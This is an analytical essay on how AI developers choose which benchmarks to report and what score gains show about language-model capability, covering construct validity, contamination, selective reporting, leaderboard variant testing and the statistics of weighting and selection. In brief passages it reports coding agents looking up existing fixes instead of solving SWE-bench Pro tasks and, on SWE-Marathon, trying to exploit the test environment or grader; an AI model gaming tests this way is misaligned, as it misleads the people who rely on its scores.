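# Benchmark selection and what score gains show about a language model's capability

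## What a benchmark score is and what it is used to claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers of large language models publish benchmark scores with nearly every release. Benchmarking dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes DARPA's method, which combined concrete problems, public data for building models, and a separate set of test cases that the models had never seen.

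Benchmark scores now matter outside research. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note that they are central to the marketing of new models and to the EU's AI Act, which uses benchmarks as one factor in classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Developers also have many benchmarks to choose from. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 in 61 reports that major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025. A reader who sees a score rise therefore has to work out whether the model has improved, and at what.

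### How a test is built and scored

SWE-bench Pro is a test of software engineering that the data company Scale AI released in September 2025. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 code repositories, which store each project's code and a record of every change to it (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Each task is based on two consecutive versions of a project, the later of which fixed a bug or added a feature. The model starts from the earlier version, and its work is marked using the tests that the programmers wrote for the change. Human experts write up the problem, list the requirements and, where needed, name the functions that the tests use. In one task the model has to make Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, fall back on Google Books when Amazon has no record of a title.

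The model runs inside a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, and then submits a change to the code. The task counts as resolved only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The score, or resolve rate, is the share of tasks resolved. The headline figure usually covers the 731 public tasks. Another 276 come from the private code of startups, and Scale holds 858 more in reserve to check for overfitting.

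If a model resolves a share p of n randomly sampled tasks, the 95% margin of error on its resolve rate is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 43.6% on 731 tasks has a margin of 3.6 points either way. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard shows these margins and uses them to rank models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so the three highest entries, at 61.5%, 59.1% and 55.0%, share first place.

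### Averages and rankings

A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks that a developer or a leaderboard reports together, often as one average, and someone has to set the weights. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a suite for models that operate other software, gives 40% of its total to agentic tasks and 30% to exchanges of several turns, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The effect of weights is easy to see if one treats the public and commercial sets of SWE-bench Pro as a suite of two. These are the scores that Deng and colleagues give for five models, with a spending cap of two dollars per attempt on the public set:

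| Model | Public set | Rank | Commercial set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 1 | 15.7% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 2 | 17.8% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 3 | 9.1% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 4 | 10.1% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 5 | 3.6% | 5 |

A plain average puts GPT-5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 by about half a point, but Opus leads if the commercial set gets more than about 60% of the weight.

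Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of models. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is now the number of models. Four of the five models here move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders. It doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between models, which can mislead when there are only a few models. For example, Opus leads the commercial set by 2.1 points, but the margin of error for its score alone is about 4.5 points on 276 tasks.

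### Three claims that a gain may support

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Astra* called the new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and listed scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Using scores like these to support a description like that requires three separate claims: that the model does better on these items, that it is better at the skill the test is named for, and that it is more capable in general.

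The claim about the items requires the fewest assumptions, but it does assume that the models ran under the same conditions. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks in the main run of Deng and colleagues, but only 25.9% with the spending cap. Scaffolds also affect scores. When the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran several models on one common scaffold for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. The order is reversed in their developers' own figures, which are 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

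It also assumes that the marking is right. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the public set, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of their tests reject correct work over details missing from the prompt, and others accept incomplete work. By then, the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken ones. But broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points came from tasks that OpenAI considers sound.

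Skill at software engineering is a construct, an ability that a test is meant to measure but that can't be observed directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the broad background concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument, and the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go from the concept to the instrument without defining the concept precisely. Here the concept is skill at software engineering and the instrument is 731 tasks with their tests. The precise definition would be something like "making a specified change to an existing codebase without breaking it", which covers much less than a software engineer's job.

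Inferring skill from test items is partly a matter of ordinary statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using a score to predict how a model would do on new items of the same sort: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. SWE-bench Pro has plenty of items, but they are hardly independent draws. All 731 come from 11 repositories, and Deng and colleagues found some repositories where every model scored below 10% and others where some models scored above 50%. For predicting performance on an unseen project, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 11 than to 731, and the reported margin of error of 3.6 points is too small.

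Supporting a claim about capability also takes evidence beyond the score itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of construct validity in language-model tests, lists several kinds. Content validity is whether the tasks cover the important aspects of the skill. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same skill, and discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of different skills. The commercial set of SWE-bench Pro offers a little evidence of this sort. The five models kept mostly the same order on its private code, but their scores dropped, by ten points in GPT-5's case.

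A language model has become more capable in general if it does better across a much wider range of tasks than any one test covers. A gain on a single test supports that claim only if the skill it measures rises and falls with many others. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objected that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress without showing that the skills tested are linked to others in this way. Abilities can improve unevenly. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. But the same survey also records scores rising together in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, as they would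 if general capability were increasing.

### Three ways a gain can mislead

The tests in a comparison may have been selected, and the choice of tests can affect the result even when no one is dishonest. This effect is called task selection bias. For example, based on the figures in the table, OpenAI could truthfully have announced that GPT-5 led on the public set of SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic could truthfully have announced that Claude Opus 4.1 led on the benchmark's commercial set.

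A score may also rise because the developer prepared the model for the test. The clearest case is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. SWE-bench Verified is an older set of 500 tasks from public Python projects. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. The same probing found rarer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro. Preparation can also be legitimate, such as when a developer trains a model on many new tasks of the same kind. The gain is then real, but it may be limited to that kind of task.

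A benchmark may also measure something other than the ability it is named for. ARC-AGI has "general intelligence" in its name, but Stanford HAI describes it as a test of one form of abstraction and pattern inference. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS caught agents looking up the existing fix in the project's history or on the internet. A score earned this way measures the ability to search, so CAIS had to block both routes. When Deng and colleagues ran the test with only the problem statement, without the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop mainly to correct solutions failing because the tests required particular names. That is a good reason to supply the details, but the benchmark then measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification and omits a large part of the job, which is working out what the client wants.

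### What "arbitrary" can mean

Critics who call a choice of benchmarks arbitrary may have any of several complaints in mind. The most serious is that the developer picked the tests after seeing the results. This selective reporting makes the model look better than it is, even if every test is excellent. A milder complaint is that the developer chose the tests by convention. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified became a standard entry in release announcements. Such a fixed custom makes cherry-picking harder, but it also keeps old and widely leaked tests in use.

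The tests may not represent the tasks people care about. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review in which 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, where the makers use whatever items are easiest to get. Finally, the developer may not have given a rule for choosing the tests. The selection could still be fair, but an outsider has no way to check. Stating a rule does not fix the other problems. For their own study, Akhtar and colleagues included tests from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports, a clear rule that favors tests already in wide use.

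### How the usual tests changed

GLUE, released in 2018, averaged scores on nine tasks of English understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models overtook its human baseline in about a year, and SuperGLUE, a harder suite of the same type, followed. MMLU, from 2020, used multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models now match or exceed the human baseline on both SuperGLUE and MMLU. Attention has since shifted to agent tasks, such as repairing real software in SWE-bench or operating an ordinary computer in OSWorld. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%.

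Tests also saturate faster, meaning that leading models soon score so high that the test no longer separates them. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 expert questions whose makers meant it to stay hard, rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year. Stanford HAI puts the gain at 30 points. In the September table of Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the top seven models scored between 95% and 97% on that benchmark.

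Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure saturation across 60 tests. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. By this index, 29 of the 60 tests were highly saturated. That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of tasks where the full number would normally go, which makes the noise look larger. The index for the September SWE-bench Verified figures is 0.92 with their setting and 0.17 with all 500 tasks. Switching to the full number moved about four in five of the 60 tests into a different saturation band but mostly kept their order. The 1.6-point gap between the first and fifth models on SWE-bench Verified is within the margin of error on either setting.

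When a valid test is saturated, the leading models have mastered its task, which Akhtar and colleagues count as progress. They use "stagnation" for tests on which the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum. Test makers have meanwhile turned to much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and each attempt uses an average of 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The coding agents in its first results solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts they tried to bypass the task by exploiting the test environment or the grader.

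## What developers choose to report

Developers have hundreds of benchmarks to choose from when they announce a model, and the usual ones change every year or two. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are Western, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements for 112 of the models named at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 different ones.

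### A small common core

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most frequent was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analyzed. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone who wants to compare two new models on the same benchmark will therefore often find that only one of the developers reported it.

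These percentages make the field look somewhat more fragmented than it is, because a test that one developer used once counts as much as AIME 2025. According to Baack and colleagues' breakdown, about 17 of the benchmarks were each used by six or more of the 11 developers. The dataset also covers models that generate images, audio or video, and nobody would expect a video model and a coding model to share tests.

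Preferences within the common core differ between groups of developers. GPQA Diamond, which tests hard science questions, ranks first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, ranks first for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and fourteenth for closed models. The ranks are based on the square root of the number of developers times the number of releases, which keeps a developer with many releases from raising the ranks of the benchmarks it prefers.

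### What developers call the tests

The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has put it under "text" and "post-training". Some of these labels are only table headings, and solving a hard programming problem takes reasoning, so not all of the other announcements mislabeled the test. But a reader who sees a higher score under "reasoning" may take it as evidence about reasoning in general, when the model has improved at programming problems.

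Baack and colleagues also examined five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, at least one of which appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. The tests' makers describe them in broad terms, but the questions lean toward science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), to very different degrees. GPQA Diamond has only physics, chemistry and biology questions. About 82% of Humanity's Last Exam is on STEM subjects, counting medicine, and mathematics alone makes up 41%. The STEM share is close to half for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and for MMMU, whose questions include images. It is a third for MMLU itself. A gain on GPQA Diamond is therefore hardly evidence of better knowledge of law or history, both of which MMLU covers.

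Known errors in a test don't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues recorded came after that estimate. Developers may have judged the problem tolerable, since chemistry, biology and medicine make up less than a fifth of the test.

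### Tests that developers make themselves

Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 were created wholly or partly by a developer that reported its own model's score on them. Nineteen of the 36 date from 2025, and OpenAI alone reported scores on ten of its own. Benchmark authors increasingly work in industry. Among benchmarks published in 2025 that Western developers reported, 64.5% of authors had industry affiliations.

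A developer that writes a test knows before anyone else which skills it measures. The developer can train its model for those skills, or publish the test only if the model does well. But developers also see how people use their models and can afford to pay experts, so they are well placed to write tests of realistic work. Bias is less of a concern when rivals also use the test. For example, OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is the eighth most popular test overall and the sixth most popular among Chinese developers, who have no reason to favor an OpenAI test.

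The study covers a single year, so it can't establish whether announcements have become more fragmented. It also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. Developers usually put bias and safety results there, which is probably why none of the 231 benchmarks deals with either. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the others reviewed the assignments. The findings about what the tests cover depend on those categories, but the 63.2% and 38.5% figures don't.

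### Scores from a single source

Outsiders could make up for a developer's choices about what to report by running the same tests themselves. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined existing databases of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

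The one party reporting a score may be an independent leaderboard, so the 98.2% figure doesn't show how often developers tested their own models. It also depends on which results contributors had added to the databases, and most of the 5,816 models are far from the frontier. The leading models probably have more scores from second parties, because many outsiders test them. The disagreement between organizations is more worrying. They may have run the models with different settings, but readers usually can't check, because in 96.5% of cases the published record lacks at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, Reuel and colleagues found the settings in 16.6% of the outsiders' reports and in none of the developers'.

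### Results that developers hold back

Surveys like these cover only published results, so they miss any that developers withheld. If one company runs 40 benchmarks and reports the best 15, and another runs only 15 and reports them all, their announcements look alike. Such surveys therefore can't establish how common selective reporting is, although researchers can use statistical tests to look for traces of it in published scores, as the section on combined scales explains.

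Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, gives a rare view of unpublished results because developers test unreleased models there under aliases. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points would be expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

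Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled the Arena's contests from January to March 2025. They found 27 private models from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. The Arena let these developers publish the score of the model they preferred and keep the others private.

When a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score is too high on average, even if nobody cheats. A measured score reflects the model's real strength plus some luck in the prompts and voters, so the variant with the highest score tends to be lucky as well as good. This inflates the published score by an amount calculated in the next section.

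To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where many of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap can easily arise by chance. Publishing only the higher score would still have put Cohere 8.5 points above the average of the two.

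They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in voter preference. If so, choosing the higher-scoring variant gives users a model that Arena voters prefer, and only the part of its score due to chance is misleading.

Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more variants. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. Testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different setup. The experiments with real models are better evidence, although each involved only two submissions.

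Private testing also gives a developer more of the Arena's data, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain was real on the kind of prompt that Arena visitors write, but other tasks benefited little.

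The Arena's operators disputed the study when it came out, saying that every developer was welcome to submit more models, that they had described pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public couldn't use. Cohere also had a stake, because it competed on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely its own model appeared. But equal access wouldn't solve the selection problem, because if every developer tested 27 variants, all the published scores would be too high. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Scoring the chosen model again on new votes would also remove the part of its score that was due to luck.

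### Comparing two current launches

Even the scores that developers do publish can be hard to compare. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are among the strongest current models. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers 14 tests. It has scores for an OpenAI model on 11 of them and for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven. These are the seven tests with scores for all three companies:

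| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial (computer use) | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work) | 66.1% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
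| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads on six of the seven. Anthropic included AutomationBench, where Gemini leads, so it didn't limit the table to tests its own model won. The conditions aren't always equal. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Gemini at a medium one, so part of the gap may come from how long each model worked. The table also includes CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, but that row compares different models, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, and according to a footnote, each lab's score comes from different tasks. Without that row, Anthropic compares Fable 5.2 directly with GPT-6 Astra on ten tests, and Fable leads on all of them.

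GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, isn't in the table. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions six of the tests that OpenAI cited at the launch:

- Agents' Last Exam
- Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1
- the Vals Science Index
- FrontierCode 2.0
- LifeVal
- Harvey LAB-AA v1.1

Anthropic's table includes only two of these, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. The FrontierCode result compares OpenAI's new model with OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, so it doesn't help compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

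OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. Whether that beats Fable 5.2 depends on the starting figure. OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra at its launch, according to The Free Press Journal, which would put GPT-6.2 Astra at 73.6%, just behind Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, which would put GPT-6.2 Astra at 77.1%, ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI called its result a new high, which fits the higher figure better. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, settled the order on this test. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows GPT-6.2 Astra leading on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5.2 leading on the firm's overall index.

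Different versions of a benchmark cause a similar problem. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, while Anthropic reported 79.5% for the same model on part of OSWorld 2.1. Despite their similar names, these are different tests, so the difference between the scores isn't evidence about the model.

Safeguards also complicate comparisons, because Fable models pass many questions on biology and cybersecurity to a weaker Claude model. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but, as Newsroom America reports, it noted that Fable's results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model. A tester could instead count such tasks as failures, or accept the weaker model's answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier model, Fable 5, scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index with the fallback answers and 74% with refusals counted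 as failures. The better method depends on whether one wants to know how the product serves a customer or what the model does by itself.

### Ordinary reasons for changing tests

CodingFleet reproduces ten rows of Anthropic's June 2026 table for Claude Fable 5. Only one of them, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, is unchanged in the Fable 5.2 table. Two others, OSWorld and FrontierCode, appear in different versions, and the remaining seven, including SWE-bench Pro and GPQA Diamond, are gone.

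One innocent reason to leave out a benchmark is saturation. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 94.5% and the other three models in CodingFleet's table scored between 91.3% and 94.3%, so the test could barely separate them. Sometimes a test goes from too hard to too easy between one model and the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly perfect, while its predecessor's was only 7.8%, according to The Next Web (2026). Reporting the next model's score on that test would be almost pointless.

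But saturation doesn't explain every change. Fable 5 scored only 13.3% on the Legal Agent Benchmark and 38.6% on Blueprint-Bench 2, so there was plenty of room for improvement on both. The model also led on both in June. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic dropped them from the table to save space, because other tests seemed more useful, or because it disliked the new results.

Developers also need new tests when models acquire new skills. All 12 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues classed as strategic planning came out in 2025, as did seven of the 13 for coordinating software tools. A developer that had used only tests from 2023 would have had little to report on either skill.

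Cost also affects what developers report. Heiner (2026) argues in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* that good tests are expensive to build, though Heiner's employer, Surge AI, sells data to AI developers and so benefits from that view. Tests can also be expensive to run. One attempt at every task in SWE-Marathon takes about 540 million tokens. A developer that wants to compare its model with three rivals has to pay for four such runs or rely on figures from elsewhere. This may explain some of the blanks in launch tables.

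### A developer that published its rule

A developer can remove some of the doubt by explaining how it chose its tests. InfiX AI did this in November 2026 in *InfiX-V1* (2026), the technical report on its model of that name. It started with 44 candidates, which it calls evaluation units, and measured four things about each:

- **Popularity:** how many of 24 reports on other base models (models before their final stages of training) include the test.
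- **Stability:** how much the score moves between versions of a model saved near the end of training.
- **Confidence:** how well two halves of the test agree, and what share of model pairs it can reliably tell apart.
- **Redundancy:** how closely its ranking of models matches the rankings from other tests in the same field.

InfiX kept the most popular benchmarks unless they were redundant. It kept one benchmark from each group of near-duplicates (rank correlation above 0.6) and dropped those that were both rarely used and of low quality. This left 23 benchmarks. Four of them fell below its quality floor, but InfiX kept them so that readers could compare its results with other reports. It warns against reading much into small differences on these four. Two of them, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, rank second and third in popularity in the survey by Baack and colleagues.

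The report compares the chosen suite with 5,000 random selections from the same pool and with a suite based on popularity alone. The chosen tests reliably separate 74.6% of model pairs on average, compared with 71.8% for the random suites and 71.9% for the popular one. This improvement is modest, and a random suite could have done as well, since nine in ten scored between 67.7% and 75.8%. The popular suite was clearly worse at preserving the order of models. Compared with a ranking on all 44 candidates, it reverses about 17% of model pairs, while the chosen suite reverses about 12% and a random suite about 11% on average. These percentages are calculated from the report's figures for Kendall's τ, which equals one minus twice the share of reversed pairs when there are no ties.

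A published rule makes it harder to pick tests for their results, but still possible. InfiX assembled the pool of 44 itself and doesn't state that it fixed the rule before seeing its own model's scores. Choosing tests carefully also doesn't make small differences in the average meaningful. InfiX-V1's base model averages 80.59, compared with 80.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 80.24 for Ling-3.1-Flash. InfiX calls InfiX-V1 "on par with" the DeepSeek model, which scores 0.31 points higher, and "ahead of" Ling, which scores 0.35 points lower.

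Ling's rank depends on one Chinese reading test, C3, on which it scored 70.76% while the other seven models all scored at least 97%. Without C3, Ling would come first with an average of 80.7, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 80.1 and InfiX-V1 at 79.8.

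## What theory says about choosing tests

In the InfiX comparison, removing one Chinese reading test changed which model ranked first. Such reversals are possible whenever each of two models beats the other on at least one test. Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 70 on three tests, and model B scores 80, 75 and 68. B has the higher plain average, 74.3 to 73.3. But if the first test counts twice, A leads 77.5 to 75.75.

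### Weights and dominance

A's lead over B in a weighted average is Σwᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of test i and dᵢ is A's score minus B's. The differences here are +10, −15 and +2. Because each model wins at least one test, either model can be put ahead by giving enough weight to a test it wins. If the second and third tests split the remaining weight equally, A leads when the first test has more than about 39% of the total.

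A model ranks above its rival under every choice of positive weights only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. It is then said to dominate the rival. *PerfArena* (2026) uses dominance to compare models by how efficiently their code runs, because a phone maker may care most about energy and a cloud company about speed. GPT-6 Astra dominates 11 other models on one set of programming problems and 10 on another.

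*PerfArena* treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. On the second set, GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Opus 5.5 only because Astra's code has lower peak memory use. If Opus's code is faster by too little for the test to detect, someone who cares only about speed should still prefer Opus.

Dominance also becomes less likely as the number of tests grows. If two models are equally likely to win each test and the results are independent, the chance that one of them wins all n tests is 2/2ⁿ, which is 25% for three tests and about 0.2% for ten. In Anthropic's launch table, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra on all ten tests that compared them directly, so no reweighting of those ten could put Astra ahead, though adding a test that Anthropic left out could. When no model dominates all the others, one can report a shortlist instead of a winner. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*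 (2026) removes a model only if another is better on every objective, which leaves three models when the objectives are code, mathematics and following instructions.

When a suite includes two nearly identical tests, the skill they share counts twice, even if nobody changes the weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose that similar tasks share their weight. Under their rules, every task keeps some weight, near-copies get nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy affects only the tasks close to it. But the designer has to decide how to measure similarity between tasks, so the weights still depend partly on judgment.

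In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tried a version of this on 148 benchmarks that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. Padding the set with copies of existing benchmarks moved each configuration by an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting, but by only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared weight. However, the two methods predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks about equally well, so there is little sign that sharing weight makes a ranking more accurate.

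### A selected success as evidence

A reader can work out how much a reported gain should change their mind by dividing the probability of seeing the report if the model has improved by the probability of seeing it if the model hasn't. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds that the model has improved by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a developer names one test in advance. The test detects a real improvement 80% of the time (its power) and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. A positive result is then 16 times as likely (0.80/0.05) if the model improved as if it did not. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance of improvement should now be 94% confident.

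Now suppose that the developer runs 20 independent tests of this kind and announces one success. If the model hasn't improved, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. If it has improved, at least one success is almost certain. The ratio is about 1.6, and the same reader should be only 61% confident. The ratio falls quickly as the number of tests grows:

| Tests run | Chance of a success without improvement | Evidence ratio |
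|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 87% | 1.1 |

But launch tables usually list many gains, and luck rarely produces that many. The chance of five or more false alarms in 20 independent tests is about 0.26%, so a developer that can show five successes has a ratio of nearly 400. This calculation only addresses luck. Training on material that resembles the tests could also raise many scores together, and if the tests share sources of error, false alarms will also tend to occur together.

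Publishing the failures would also change the calculation, because each success multiplies the odds of an improvement by 16 and each failure divides them by 4.75. Eight successes and 12 failures together multiply the odds by about 33. Seven successes and 13 failures multiply them by about 0.43, which makes an improvement less likely. An announcement that lists only the seven successes would therefore look like strong evidence of an improvement, even though the full results count against one.

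Selection does less harm if the reader knows how many tests the developer ran. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees randomly chosen results with one who sees the best results from a larger batch and allows for the selection. One example is a French examination for teachers, where candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. If the noise in the results is normally distributed, the selected results are more informative than the same number of random ones. With exponential noise, which produces extreme high values more often, they are less informative.

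The best of 20 normal results is high but predictable. If the true value is zero, it averages 1.87 standard deviations and varies by only about 0.53. A reader who knows that the developer ran 20 tests can raise the bar for a success from the 1.64 standard deviations in the example above to 2.80, which brings the chance of a false alarm back to 5%. A real improvement on all 20 tests would still almost always produce at least one result above the higher bar, so the ratio becomes 20, slightly better than for a single test named in advance.

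This correction works only if the tests all measure the same ability and the reader knows how many tests are in the batch. Di Tillio and colleagues also discuss a classic argument that developers should end up publishing every result, because readers will assume the worst about any that are missing. It has the same weakness here, because readers rarely know which benchmarks a developer ran.

### How much selection inflates a score

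Suppose two models are equally good and the measured differences between them on 20 tests are independent normal noise. On average, the five largest differences in one model's favor will be 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations. A table of just those five tests would therefore show an average lead of about 1.2 standard deviations, even though the models are equally good.

On SWE-bench Pro, a score near 44% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the errors are independent. If all 20 tests were this noisy, the apparent lead would be about three points.

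Correlation between the tests reduces the inflation. If every pair of differences has a correlation of r, each difference consists of a part that all the tests share and a part specific to one test. Choosing tests can inflate only the specific part, so the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). It falls from 1.2 standard deviations to about 0.86 when r is 0.5, and to 0.54 when r is 0.8. Luck in the shared part can still mislead readers, even when the list of tests is fixed in advance, because it affects every test. A later section covers how closely real benchmarks agree.

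The same arithmetic applies to a developer that tries several versions of a model on one test. In the Chatbot Arena experiments by Singh and colleagues, scores had a standard error of about ten points. The higher-scoring of two identical copies should score about six points too high on average, not far from the 8.5 points they found. Meta tested 27 variants. If all were equally good, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. A model that voters prefer half the time would then appear to win 53% of votes.

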